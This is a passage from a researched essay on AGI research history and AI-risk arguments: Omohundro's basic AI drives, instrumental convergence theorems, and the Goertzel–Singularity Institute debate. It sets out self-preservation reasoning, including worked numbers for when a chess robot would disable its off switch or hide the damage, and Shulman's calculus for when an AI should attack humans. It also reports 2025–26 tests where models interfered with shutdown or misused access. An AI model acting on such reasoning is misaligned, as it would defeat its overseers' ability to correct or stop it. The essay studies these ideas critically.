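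Novamente and the Singularity Institute provided the project's seed funding in 2008. In a 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Goertzel said this support was instrumental in getting the project started. The Singularity Institute's support was surprising because Yudkowsky had tried five years earlier to persuade Goertzel that he wasn't ready to build a superhuman AI, and nothing in their public exchange suggests that Goertzel had changed his mind.

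Goertzel took the title of director of research at the Institute while it was helping to fund OpenCog, but other people ran the rest of its research. The two efforts were never combined, though this was occasionally discussed. The title therefore made the Institute and the AGI researchers look closer than they were, and an outsider could reasonably have thought that Goertzel, the best-known organiser of AGI research, was also in charge of the best-known attempt to make AGI safe.

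The relationship weakened when Tyler Emerson handed leadership of the Institute to Michael Vassar. The Institute decided that OpenCog no longer fit its focus, and after some delay Goertzel gave up his title because he was no longer directing any of its research. He stayed on as an adviser and described the break without bitterness. By 2010 the Institute's researchers were doing no practical AGI work. In his IEET essay, Goertzel attributes this to their belief that building AGI without a proof of safety would probably kill everyone. That belief would have been a good reason to drop OpenCog, but he doesn't say it was why they did.

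OpenCog also put Hibbard's case for openness into practice. Publishing code lets more people find mistakes, but it also lets more people build the system. Suppose a single closed project has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If ten groups use its published code and each independently runs the same risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Outside inspection would have to reduce each group's risk to about 0.5% to bring the total back to 5%. Hibbard also wanted governments to regulate AI, which could limit the number of groups.

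### The later conferences

The second conference, AGI-09, took place in Arlington, Virginia, a year after Memphis. In *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and his fellow editors reported 67 submissions and called this a substantial increase, although the Memphis organisers had counted 66. The earlier figure may have included workshop papers. The organisers were stricter this time and accepted about half the submissions, 33, as full papers, along with 13 position papers. They again left the wider implications of AGI to a workshop after the conference, but AGI-09's *The Future of AI* announced that the workshop would now last a full day and include invited talks.

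The researchers also set up a journal and a society, like those of an ordinary academic field. The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, which Wang edits, began publication in 2009. The AGI Society, which runs the conferences and owns the journal, registered as a nonprofit in Delaware in September 2011. Goertzel chairs it, Wang is vice chair, and Hutter sits on the board.

More than 200 people came to the 2011 conference at Google's headquarters in California. In a report excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Report on Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence published*, Goertzel wrote that several participants noticed less of a "wild-eyed maverick feel" than before and more of a sense of normal science. The series' first formal papers on AI safety appeared at the 2011 and 2012 meetings. *Report on the Sixth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (Kühnberger,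 Rudolph and Wang, 2013) describes the 2013 meeting in Beijing, which took place alongside the main international AI conference. The AGI conferences were still small, but mainstream researchers no longer needed to avoid them, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the leaders of deep learning, gave a keynote talk in Quebec in 2014.

The nineteenth conference, AGI-26, was at San Francisco State University. By then the largest AI companies had adopted the term "AGI", which Goertzel and his friends had chosen, and many people used it to mean large language models like those behind ChatGPT. Wang objects to this usage and still lists several unrelated approaches to AGI. Deep learning had produced the most capable systems, and most of the designs from Memphis had contributed little to them.

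### Whether AGI had arrived

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published on 10 September, pointed out that neither had given a definition or a test. The Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed from Alan Turing's imitation game onwards, and stated that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

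Astra's score on one of these tests, ARC-AGI-3, depended heavily on how the testers set it up. The test puts an AI in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and the AI must work out the goal and how each environment behaves. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it loses some of its earlier reasoning between requests, and 99.9% with software that preserved that reasoning. Which score is fairer depends on whether one counts the software as part of the system. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

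Astra's other results were uneven. OpenAI reported that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench. OpenAI had also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and that Astra had then formalised and checked it. The AGI Society warned against crediting Astra with the combined abilities of OpenAI's systems.

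The disagreement is partly about the word "general". In 2007 Wang and Goertzel defined AGI as a system with the "potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". Under that definition, a system's score on a new task doesn't settle whether it is AGI, because it also matters whether the system can learn that task and others. People who think AGI means solving the problems that humans can solve will give more weight to the scores. Researchers could run far better tests in 2026 than in Bethesda twenty years earlier, but they still had not agreed on what the tests should measure.

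## Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AI would protect itself and seek resources

In a ten-minute slot at the workshop after the Memphis conference, Steve Omohundro argued that a robot built to play chess could be dangerous. He was responding to Ronald Arkin, who had ended a talk on military robots by suggesting that some of the audience might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro said that without careful design, a chess robot would stop people from unplugging it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

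Bostrom's paperclip machine illustrates what a very powerful system might do with a badly chosen goal. Omohundro tried to show that almost any goal, however harmless, leads to the same few intermediate aims.

### The robot and the premises

Omohundro ran a company called Self-Aware Systems and had presented an earlier version of the argument at the Singularity Summit in 2007. That version, published as *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), named four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper for the Memphis conference, defines a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so the claim is about default behaviour, which designers may be able to prevent.

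The argument assumes that a system has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it, that it can predict what its actions will lead to, including their effects on itself, and that it can change its own software or hardware or find a way to do so. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript that Omohundro (2009) approved, he says it makes no difference whether the builders used neural networks, logical rules or simulated evolution. He applies the argument to every system discussed at the conference, once it becomes powerful enough.

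The robot doesn't need feelings either. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) uses similar language about what AIs want and fear, and explains that readers can take it as metaphor. A system that plans well enough towards an objective will act as if it had such wants.

Ordinary chess programs don't meet the second premise. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post on a research blog at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the moves it searches. This is correct even for stronger chess programs, because they have no representation of a plug or of the person about to pull it. Omohundro's robot, however, can reason about the room it is in. The objection therefore limits the argument to systems that model the world. It was a reasonable complaint against anyone who applied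 the argument to the chess software of the time.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalls that he had expected his lecture audiences to agree that there was a problem and start looking for solutions. Instead, people stood up, red in the face and screaming. He adds that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic.

### Why it would improve itself

A change to the robot's own program affects every game it plays afterward. Suppose the robot wins 800 games a year. If it stopped playing for a month to rewrite its search method, it would miss about 67 wins. If it then won 850 games a year, it would make up the loss in 16 months and be ahead after that. The longer the robot expects to last, the more such improvements are worth making.

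But if the robot accidentally changes its goal while rewriting its code to search faster, it may spend the rest of its existence on something worthless by the standard of its present goal. Omohundro concluded that such systems would study themselves closely before changing anything, and would explicitly write down any goals their builders had left implicit in the code.

Omohundro didn't think builders could prevent self-improvement by forbidding it. If they block the robot's access to its own code, the block becomes another obstacle to its goal. If they give it a kind of revulsion at editing itself, it can write a second program to do the improved computation, or add a new layer on top of the old code and edit only that. He called trying to close every such route hopeless and described self-improvement as "in some sense a force of nature", citing the $8 billion human self-improvement industry.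 That figure is weak support, since it shows only that many people want to improve themselves, and many others don't try.

Salib draws the opposite conclusion from the danger that a rewrite could go wrong. People have reason to fear building an AI more capable than themselves because they can't be sure it will share their goals. An AI has the same reason to fear building a more capable AI, unless it has found a way to ensure shared goals that its makers haven't. How much this matters depends on the kind of improvement. Searching chess positions faster or buying a better processor leaves an AI's goals unchanged. Training a successor from scratch might give it different goals, and the largest gains in AI have mostly come from training new systems.

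### Why it would act like a maximiser

The next step comes from economics. Suppose a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay a dollar for each move to a preferred city. The traveller pays to go from Memphis to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis, and has spent three dollars to end up in the same place. A ticket seller could repeat this until the traveller ran out of money.

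Omohundro relied on a theorem that began with John von Neumann's work in the 1940s. It implies that an agent avoids every loss of this kind only if it behaves as though it maximised expected utility and updated its probabilities correctly on new evidence. Competitors in markets and in nature push people and animals towards this behaviour, but only where somebody is already exploiting a weakness. A machine that can inspect its own design could also remove weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited. Omohundro therefore expected self-improving systems of all kinds to converge on the same design.

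Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh examined this step in *AI prediction case study 5*, a paper written for a 2012 conference on the impacts of AGI. They accept that an AI could develop the drives, since every step would help it towards its goal, but they think Omohundro needs further assumptions to show that it very probably would. The theorem shows that an imperfect agent can be exploited, but not that it will lose much. People waste money on extended warranties, but most travellers would notice they were being exploited by the time they were back where they started.

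Becoming a maximiser also has a drawback. Such an agent gives up anything its utility function leaves out if doing so raises the total even slightly. Suppose a household robot follows a few hundred loosely connected habits, including keeping its voice down at night. If it compresses them into one formula and forgets that one, it will be noisy whenever noise saves time. A robot that doesn't fully understand its own habits could reasonably decide to leave them as they are. Armstrong and his colleagues add that a group of agents might agree not to become perfectly rational in order to get along.

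Their other evidence is less persuasive. They observe that many people, though intelligent and with goals of their own, avoid becoming more rational or turn down high-powered careers. One reader replied that somebody who gives up some reasoning ability for pleasure has traded a means for an end, which is what the theory predicts.

A more basic difficulty is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that sits in a corner for ever, for example, maximises the time it spends there. To conclude from the theorem that a robot would be dangerous, one also has to assume that its goals are fairly simple and concern things in the world that more power would help it obtain. Armstrong and his colleagues think this is plausible, because human morality is hard to write into a program, but they point out that it is an assumption. They compare the argument to supply and demand curves in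 economics, which are useful even though no real buyer behaves exactly like the model.

The remaining drives, however, don't depend on perfect rationality. A robot with inconsistent preferences about cities may still want to win at chess, and if it can foresee that being unplugged would stop it from winning, it has a reason to stay plugged in.

### Guarding the goal

Like Yudkowsky in 2001 and Bostrom in 2003, Omohundro expected a capable system to resist changes to its goal. The chess robot would resist having to spend half its time on checkers, because it would then win about half as many chess games. Omohundro also imagined a book-loving agent that an arsonist persuades to burn books. The altered agent would work against its old goal rather than merely neglect it.

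Omohundro allowed three exceptions, which all arise because the utility function is itself a physical thing stored in the machine:

- The goal may refer to the stored function. If a system scores points for every second that its stored utility function reads zero, it does best by setting the function to zero. Nobody is likely to build this on purpose.
- The function may take up so much memory that a system short of space gains by deleting the parts it doesn't expect to use.
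- The system may want to deter an enemy. If it adds a desire for revenge, even at its own expense, and lets the enemy see the new code, its threat to retaliate becomes believable. Omohundro credited this case to Carl Shulman, who writes on AI risk.

Five years later, Omohundro (2013) added in *Rational agents have universal drives* that a system will accept a changed goal if it expects the alternative to be worse. A chess robot that would win 4,000 more games if left alone will resist a change that makes checkers half of its goal, because it would then win only 2,000 games of chess. If the only alternative is being scrapped, it will accept the change, since 2,000 wins are better than none. A defeated military system might similarly accept new goals that keep part of the old ones, and a criminal system might let people add respect for the law to its utility function to avoid prison. People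 can therefore correct such a system as long as they can credibly threaten it, but this is little help once the system is stronger than they are.

Pei Wang attacked the idea of a fixed goal. *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (Wang, 2012) describes a system with many goals at once, some precise and some vague, which often conflict. The system never has enough time or memory to consult all of them, and it can't keep a full record of how it derived one goal from another. If its designers tell it to keep a house tidy, it may derive the goal of putting things in boxes, then of having more boxes, and after a year it may be collecting boxes in a house that is no tidier. Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence* discusses the distinction between original and derived goals at more length, treating an animal's innate drives as its original goals and all its other motives as derived from them.

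Wang agreed that an AI's derived goals would very probably include self-protection and the pursuit of resources, but called this "only half of the story". He argued that everybody has some goals that would be dangerous if pursued at all costs, and that other goals usually hold them back. He wanted designers to keep such goals from becoming dominant rather than prevent them from forming. In the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), an exchange with the Singularity Institute's director, he expected friendly behaviour to come mainly from education.

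Wang's account of how learning systems behave is more realistic than Omohundro's, and it weakens the claim that the first goal will last. But it is less reassuring about safety. If derived goals can drift away from the ones the designers supplied, the designers have less control over the result. Unlike an omniscient robot, which would protect its goal perfectly, Wang's robot might lose a good goal without noticing, and a resource-seeking goal could become dominant through the same drift.

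The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler also argue, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. They say it requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal stops having it at that same moment, so it never has the goal while neglecting the means. This may be right about rationality in general, but it is less relevant to a program that chooses actions by predicted score. A chess program of this kind would treat "stop caring about chess" as one more action, predict few wins from it and rank it near the bottom.

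### Guarding the score

The chess robot will store the number of games it has won in a register, a small piece of memory. If its builders define its goal as making that number as large as possible, the robot can write in a larger number without playing chess. Omohundro compared this to experiments in which rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains pressed a lever all day and refused food.

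As with faking the count of paperclips, tampering with the register gains nothing for a robot whose goal is to win actual games. If the robot relies on the register to decide how to play, it has a reason to protect it from errors and tampering, including its own. Omohundro thought that stating the goal in terms of the world removed the problem. Giving a system such a goal is difficult, because a system trained by reinforcement learning may come to pursue the reward signal itself. Hibbard's recogniser of happy faces was a register of this kind.

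### The off switch, with numbers

A robot that no longer runs wins no more games, so it has a reason to keep running even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Suppose it expects to win 4,000 more games over its working life. It could disable its off switch, but the job would take time in which it would otherwise have won 20 games. If *p* is the chance that somebody is about to switch it off for good, the expected number of wins is

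leave the switch alone: (1 − *p*) × 4,000
disable the switch: 4,000 − 20 = 3,980

When *p* is 5%, the robot can expect 3,800 wins if it leaves the switch alone and 3,980 if it disables it, so it disables it. The two choices are equally good when *p* is 0.5%, so even a slight chance of shutdown justifies a small precaution. If *p* were 0.1%, the robot would leave the switch alone, because it would lose more wins by interrupting its games than it would save by preventing a shutdown.

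The result also depends on the risk of getting caught. If there is a 10% chance that the operators notice the damage and scrap the robot at once, disabling the switch is worth only 0.9 × 3,980 = 3,582 wins. That is less than 3,800, so the robot leaves the switch alone and keeps playing. It would disable the switch if it became good enough at hiding the damage.

The builders could instead award 4,000 points for a shutdown, to match what the robot would lose. The robot would then have no reason to touch the switch. But if it later expected only 3,000 more wins, it would gain by provoking somebody into switching it off. The builders would have to keep the shutdown award equal to the points the robot expected to earn by staying on.

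Omohundro went much further in 2013, arguing that a chess-playing robot that expects its operator to keep trying to shut it down would look for a way to stop the operator permanently, since a goal that concerns only chess doesn't rule out murder. The robot would also strengthen its computer security and store copies of itself in different places, so that no single accident could destroy them all.

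The drive is weaker for goals that somebody else can achieve equally well. If the robot values good chess played by any machine, it should agree to be shut down when its owners want the electricity for a better player. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a similar case in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goal destroys itself to leave the stronger one in charge. It also mentions AIs whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible.

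### Resources, and when to fight for them

Omohundro listed four basic resources: space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work). Nearly every goal needs some of each, and having more usually allows a better result. The chess robot could use more computing power for its search and more money for books and tutors. Stealing these would serve its goal just as well as earning them. Resources acquired early are useful for longer, so the robot also has a reason to hurry. The same drive would also have some good effects, such as leading these systems to trade and to invent better sources of energy.

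A robot that would benefit from robbing a bank will not necessarily try it. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AIs that might defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of it. Such an AI has to compare a risky attack with peaceful cooperation. If *s* is its chance of success, it gains by attacking only when

*s* × U(success) + (1 − *s*) × U(failure) > U(cooperation)

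If a successful attack is worth 100 and a failed one 0, an AI that can get 60 by cooperating should attack only if its chance of winning is above 60%. If its wants are modest, so that a small share of the world's resources already gives it 95, its chance must be above 95%. But an AI that wants as much matter as possible, and would get only 1% of it peacefully, should attack at any chance above 1%.

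Shulman suggested that if nobody can make AIs robustly safe, people could still reduce the danger by building AIs whose wants take few resources to satisfy, and by making credible promises that narrow the gap between what an AI gains from cooperation and from conquest. This is a substantial reply to Omohundro because it separates having a drive from acting on it violently. It does little about a machine so powerful that it is almost certain to win, because *s* is then close to 1 and even a modest advantage from conquest is enough to favor attacking.

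### From drives to instrumental convergence

Bostrom called Omohundro's papers on the subject pioneering, and in 2012 he restated their conclusion as the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with something else, as a traveller wants a ticket to get to Chicago. Bostrom listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He claimed that these would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and so "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

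This is more cautious than Omohundro's talk in Memphis, where he spoke of almost every sufficiently powerful system. Bostrom's argument also didn't require all systems to converge on one design. He combined the thesis with the orthogonality thesis, according to which more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might then have a final goal of no value to people and still have reason to take the resources they live on. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which reached far more readers than the proceedings of a small AGI conference, he called existential catastrophe the default outcome.

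Benson-Tilsen and Soares then tried to make the resource argument exact in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They imagine a universe divided into regions, each with resources that an agent can move and use elsewhere. Suppose the agent cares only about region A, and stripping region B takes 2 units of energy and yields 10. An ideal agent strips region B, including anyone who lives there, and uses the surplus of 8 in region A. It leaves region B alone only if taking the resources would use up at least as much as it gained. In this model, an agent can cause harm through indifference, without hostility. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that the agent can take what it likes, which Shulman questioned.

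The argument's strongest supporters have changed it little. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts that superintelligence would kill everyone. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the book's website, repeats that a machine without a survival instinct would still want to survive. It adds that a young AI facing imminent shutdown or rewriting might have to act before it was ready, which would give people a warning if they recognised it.

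### What the theorems prove

Mathematicians and philosophers have since asked how much one can conclude about an agent while knowing nothing about its goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorems in 2021. They concern Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states and the probabilities of the next state depend only on its current state and action.

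In a small example, an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. Each final state has a different reward, and the agent cares only about where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards, and in 18 of them the agent does better to stay on. Three quarters of the possible goals therefore favour staying on, and with 99 other states instead of three, 99% would. The theorems extend this counting to much larger problems with the right sort of symmetry.

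These results concern the proportion of goals for which an ideal agent would keep its options open, but they don't prove that training produces ideal agents or picks goals at random. Developers who reward a system for accepting shutdown are trying to reach the 6 assignments, and the theorem doesn't establish whether they will succeed. "Power" in these results means access to more states, so a robot that declines to lock itself in a cupboard has more power without being a threat to anybody.

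In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad draws a related distinction between two claims in Bostrom's sentence: that certain things would help with many goals, and that agents are likely to pursue them. Most people would achieve more of their goals with a billion dollars, but few organise their lives around getting it. Anyone arguing that AI will disempower humanity has to defend the second claim and also show that AI would pursue these things to that extent.

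In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow uses standard decision theory to test the idea. He imagines an AI called Sia whose desires are chosen at random, and looks for choices she is still more likely to make. He finds three biases. Sia tends to preserve her desires, because a future self with different ones would choose almost at random by her present standards. She also tends towards choices that leave more options for later and choices that leave less to chance.

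The last of these appears when several outcomes have independent random values between 0 and 1, and Sia can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between C and D. The coin toss is worth the average of two values, which is less likely to be very high or very low, so it is the best option only about 29% of the time instead of a third. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or self-improvement, and concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

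The second and third biases can conflict, because a choice that opens up more options often makes the future harder to predict. When Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* for comment, readers pressed him on this, and he said he had "no idea which of these biases will win out" in a given case. Critics also objected that his assumption of random desires is unrealistic. Sia may love one world and hate another that differs by a single grain of sand, whereas a real agent that likes paperclips will like most worlds with many paperclips. Resources would be useful far more often to an agent with desires like that. Gallow replied by asking which probabilities he should use instead, and nobody has a well-founded answer, since it depends on what training produces.

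There is also some doubt about what it means for an action to help with a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin considers two views, that the action makes success more probable or that it suits the goal in some other way, and argues that neither supports the alarming conclusion. On the first view, at least, whether an action promotes a goal depends on what it is compared with. Stealing a computer may raise the chess robot's chance of winning compared with doing nothing, but lower it compared with an evening's practice. This is a useful warning against assuming too quickly that an AI will do whatever helps with its goal, though a maximiser avoids the difficulty by comparing all its options at once.

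These objections show that the conclusion depends on AIs' actual goals and circumstances, not that the drives won't appear. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, also presents dangerous power-seeking as likely only under certain assumptions. A designer who knows an AI's goals can check directly whether the conclusion holds, as with the robot and its switch. If a system learns its goals in training, people have to examine its behavior.

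### Tests on current models

In 2025 and 2026 researchers ran many such tests. They gave models a task, along with either evidence that they would soon be shut down or replaced, or access to files and passwords that the task didn't entitle them to use. Some models interfered with the shutdown or used the access, though most did neither most of the time, and results varied widely with the model and the wording of the instructions. Telling a model plainly to allow the shutdown usually reduced the interference but didn't always end it. These results fit Omohundro's prediction fairly well, since nobody had asked the models to protect themselves and they often seemed to be trying to finish the task. But training may instead have rewarded models for getting around obstacles of any kind, or the models may have been imitating the many stories about AI in their training text. The situations were also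 artificial, and some models recognised them as tests.

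## Ben Goertzel's 2010 essay against the Singularity Institute's forecast of extinction, and the replies

Omohundro had described tendencies in AI systems that careful designers might counteract. By 2010 some supporters of the Singularity Institute went further, believing that anyone who built an AGI without first proving it safe would almost certainly kill everybody. Goertzel, who was trying to build an AGI, answered them on his blog on 29 October 2010 in "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, but he had seen no good argument that it probably would.

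### The complaints about OpenCog

Goertzel had recently written a blog post about his AGI work, and people influenced by the Institute had filled the comments. In the text that IEET republished, he says their message was that creating an AGI without a proof of friendliness was much the same as killing everyone, so they hoped OpenCog would fail. One commenter, who he thought probably had no direct link to the Institute, compared going ahead without complete certainty to committing the Holocaust. Others emailed him similar messages.

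Goertzel was still an adviser to the Institute, which had helped to pay for OpenCog, and he admired its conferences. He criticised a single belief, which he had heard in many versions and put into his own words: going on towards advanced AGI without a design for a provably safe one is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He added that people rarely explained "provably". A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under certain assumptions, and somebody has to judge whether they are reasonable. He asked whether that would be the great majority of scientists or the Institute itself.

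Goertzel also wrote that most well-informed futurists who knew the Institute's view rejected it, and he named Robin Hanson, Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom. On LessWrong, the community blog that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing on rationality, readers doubted that he was right about Bostrom. One cited Bostrom's 2003 paper, which urges caution. Another pointed out that Goertzel urged caution too, and said the relevant question was whether Bostrom thought projects like OpenCog would probably end the human race.

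### Four premises

Goertzel said that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had never found the argument set out clearly in one place, so he reconstructed it from four ideas he kept hearing. The first was that most possible minds would be indifferent to people. The second was that human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon lose them. The third was that a hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level. The fourth was that a hard takeoff from any design that is not provably friendly will very probably produce a machine with no respect for people's right to exist. He thought the conclusion followed if one accepted all four.

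Goertzel found the claim about possible minds reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. He gave his main objection to it in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), a written exchange with the Institute's director, where he recalled a guest lecture that Anna Salamon of the Institute gave in 2010 to a class he and his father taught at Rutgers University. Salamon told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When Goertzel asked why, she answered that a mind picked at random would have practically no chance of being friendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, then raise it with care.

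The best answer to this is that builders choose only a design and a way of teaching it, then accept whatever mind passes their tests, as Hibbard's engineers might have accepted a recogniser that relied too much on smiling mouths. Suppose that one mind in a million is friendly, and that a test passes every friendly mind and one unfriendly mind in 10,000. About 100 unfriendly minds will then pass for each friendly one. But if half of the minds that people are likely to build are friendly, the same test passes only one unfriendly mind for every 10,000 friendly ones. Goertzel's reply therefore removes the argument from random minds, but it leaves open how strongly human design and teaching favour friendly results, which neither side had a way to measure.

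On the second premise, Yudkowsky had argued in 2009 that leaving out a single human value could ruin the future. An AI that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. Goertzel doubted that values were that fragile. He argued that they had changed throughout history, already took many forms, and would keep changing alongside AGI. He agreed that they were complex, but thought people knew them mostly through experience and empathy, and that an AI would have to learn them the same way.

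The two were talking about different kinds of change. Societies have disagreed about duelling, slavery and the worship of gods, but people in every society have been capable of boredom and interested in other people. An AI could differ from us in ways that no human culture has. People with very different values have often lived side by side, which supports Goertzel against anyone who thinks an AI needs an exact copy of human values. But those people have usually been unable to wipe one another out easily, and a superintelligence might be able to do that to us.

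Goertzel accepted that a hard takeoff was possible and said he couldn't estimate its probability with any confidence. He thought it very unlikely until some AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual. If so, people would have some warning. But a warning is useful only if people are willing to stop when they get it, and it may do little good if one project stops while its rivals continue.

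Goertzel had no strong opinion about the odds of a good outcome if a hard takeoff began with an AGI that seemed friendly but had not been proven so. He expected the odds to depend on features of the system that researchers would discover over the following years and decades. A reader of the 2012 dialogue summarized the Institute's answer. In this summary, a hard takeoff makes the AI enormously powerful, and its goals become fixed as it comes to understand and rewrite itself. If those goals leave out anything that people value, the result will be horrible, and an AI has little chance of arriving at human values by itself. The argument depends most on the claim that the goals become fixed, since an AI whose goals remained open to correction could recover from a bad start. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro had all given reasons to expect a capable agent to protect its goals, but their reasons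 apply best to a machine that already has a definite goal.

Multiplying the probabilities of the last two premises gives a rough estimate of the risk. Someone who gives a hard takeoff a 90% chance, and disaster after it a 90% chance, should put the probability of disaster at 81%. Someone who puts each at 30% gets 9%. Even 9% is good reason to worry, but only the first person could justifiably tell Goertzel that he would probably kill everyone if he succeeded.

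Goertzel complained that the Institute's supporters kept switching between these positions. When he pressed Salamon, she fell back on saying that the risk wasn't zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Over the years, he had had much the same argument with several others, including Yudkowsky. He was right that the weaker claim can't support the stronger one, though it can still justify considerable caution, as in Yudkowsky's old argument for designing against a hard takeoff even if a slow one is more likely.

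### Proof, experiment and the cost of waiting

Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would apply to a mathematical model of a computer, while a real machine obeys physical laws, and physicists sometimes revise their understanding of those laws. He jokingly suggested that aliens might be waiting for us to reach an IQ of 333 before coming to eat us or merge with us, and asked how a proof could rule that out. He also argued that "safety" and "friendliness" are vague, so a proof that a system will pursue some exact goal is of little use to people who can't say exactly what they want. He expected any real AGI to be partly unpredictable because its computing power would be limited. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might keep its original goals through repeated changes to itself, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

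The aliens are a weak objection, since they threaten every plan equally, including his. A chip designer can prove that a circuit adds correctly without proving that the factory will make no mistakes, and the proof is still valuable because it removes one source of error. The Institute had a particular reason to want this for a machine that rewrites itself. If each rewrite has a 0.1% chance of corrupting the goal, and the chances are independent, the probability that the goal survives 1,000 rewrites is

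0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

Testing can't easily distinguish a 0.1% risk of the goal changing in each rewrite from a 0.0001% risk, but at the smaller risk the goal survives 1,000 rewrites 99.9% of the time. Goertzel's point about vague goals is much harder to answer, because a proof would preserve a badly chosen goal as reliably as a good one.

He wanted to proceed as other sciences do. Researchers would build early systems such as artificial toddlers, helpers for scientists, video game characters and robot butlers. They would study how these systems think and how they behave morally, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide together what to do next. It might build a superhuman AI, pause because of the risks, or build an "AGI Nanny", a system that would watch over people and stop dangerous technologies from getting out of control.

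Goertzel had defended this position against Yudkowsky in 2003, and Yudkowsky's reply about an AI that behaves well only while it is weak still applies. Goertzel listed a pause as one of humanity's choices, but near the end of the essay he wrote that the human race would not voluntarily halt technological progress. If he was right, the experiments might reveal a serious danger and nobody would act on it.

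His last argument was that delaying AGI would do harm, because many people die every day and he expected advanced AGI to cure diseases, extend life and help people control other dangerous inventions. He joked that if his critics could accuse him of a Holocaust, he could accuse them of killing his grandmother.

The trade can be put in numbers. About 55 million people died in 2010, out of nearly 7 billion. Suppose, very optimistically, that AGI would end all death as soon as it arrived. Each year of delay would then cost 55 million lives, and an extinction would cost 7 billion. Counting only people alive at the time, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

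55 million / 7 billion ≈ 0.8 percentage points

If future generations count, a much smaller reduction in risk is enough to justify a delay. Bostrom had calculated in 2003 that, for someone who values all possible future lives, cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify waiting more than ten million years. But Goertzel doubted that theory alone was the best way to make AGI ethical, and wanted theory to develop alongside experiments on early systems. If a year of theory alone doesn't lower the risk, the delay gains nothing, whether or not future generations count. He also thought that other technologies could destroy humanity in the meantime.

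### Muehlhauser and the Mickey Mouse machine

Luke Muehlhauser joined the Institute in September 2011 and soon became its executive director. He opened the exchange with Goertzel on 13 January 2012 by listing views they shared. Both men said they considered involuntary death bad and avoidable, thought AGI likely this century, and expected it to transform the world after either a slow or a hard takeoff. They agreed that AGI might be an existential risk and that a good outcome would take careful work. Although they wanted almost the same future, they spent most of the next two months disagreeing about what intelligence is.

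Muehlhauser defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", the ability to bring about whatever one wants in many different settings. Goertzel had long used a similar definition, the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. On either definition, a machine could be extremely intelligent and want to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel found this kind of definition useful in his work but thought it left something out, because he considered such a goal plainly stupid and somehow out of harmony with the cosmos.

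Muehlhauser answered that the goal was stupid only by Goertzel's standards. He then asked, without using the word "stupid", whether a machine that valued Mickey Mouse shapes above all else would change its utility function. He thought it wouldn't, for the reasons Omohundro had given.

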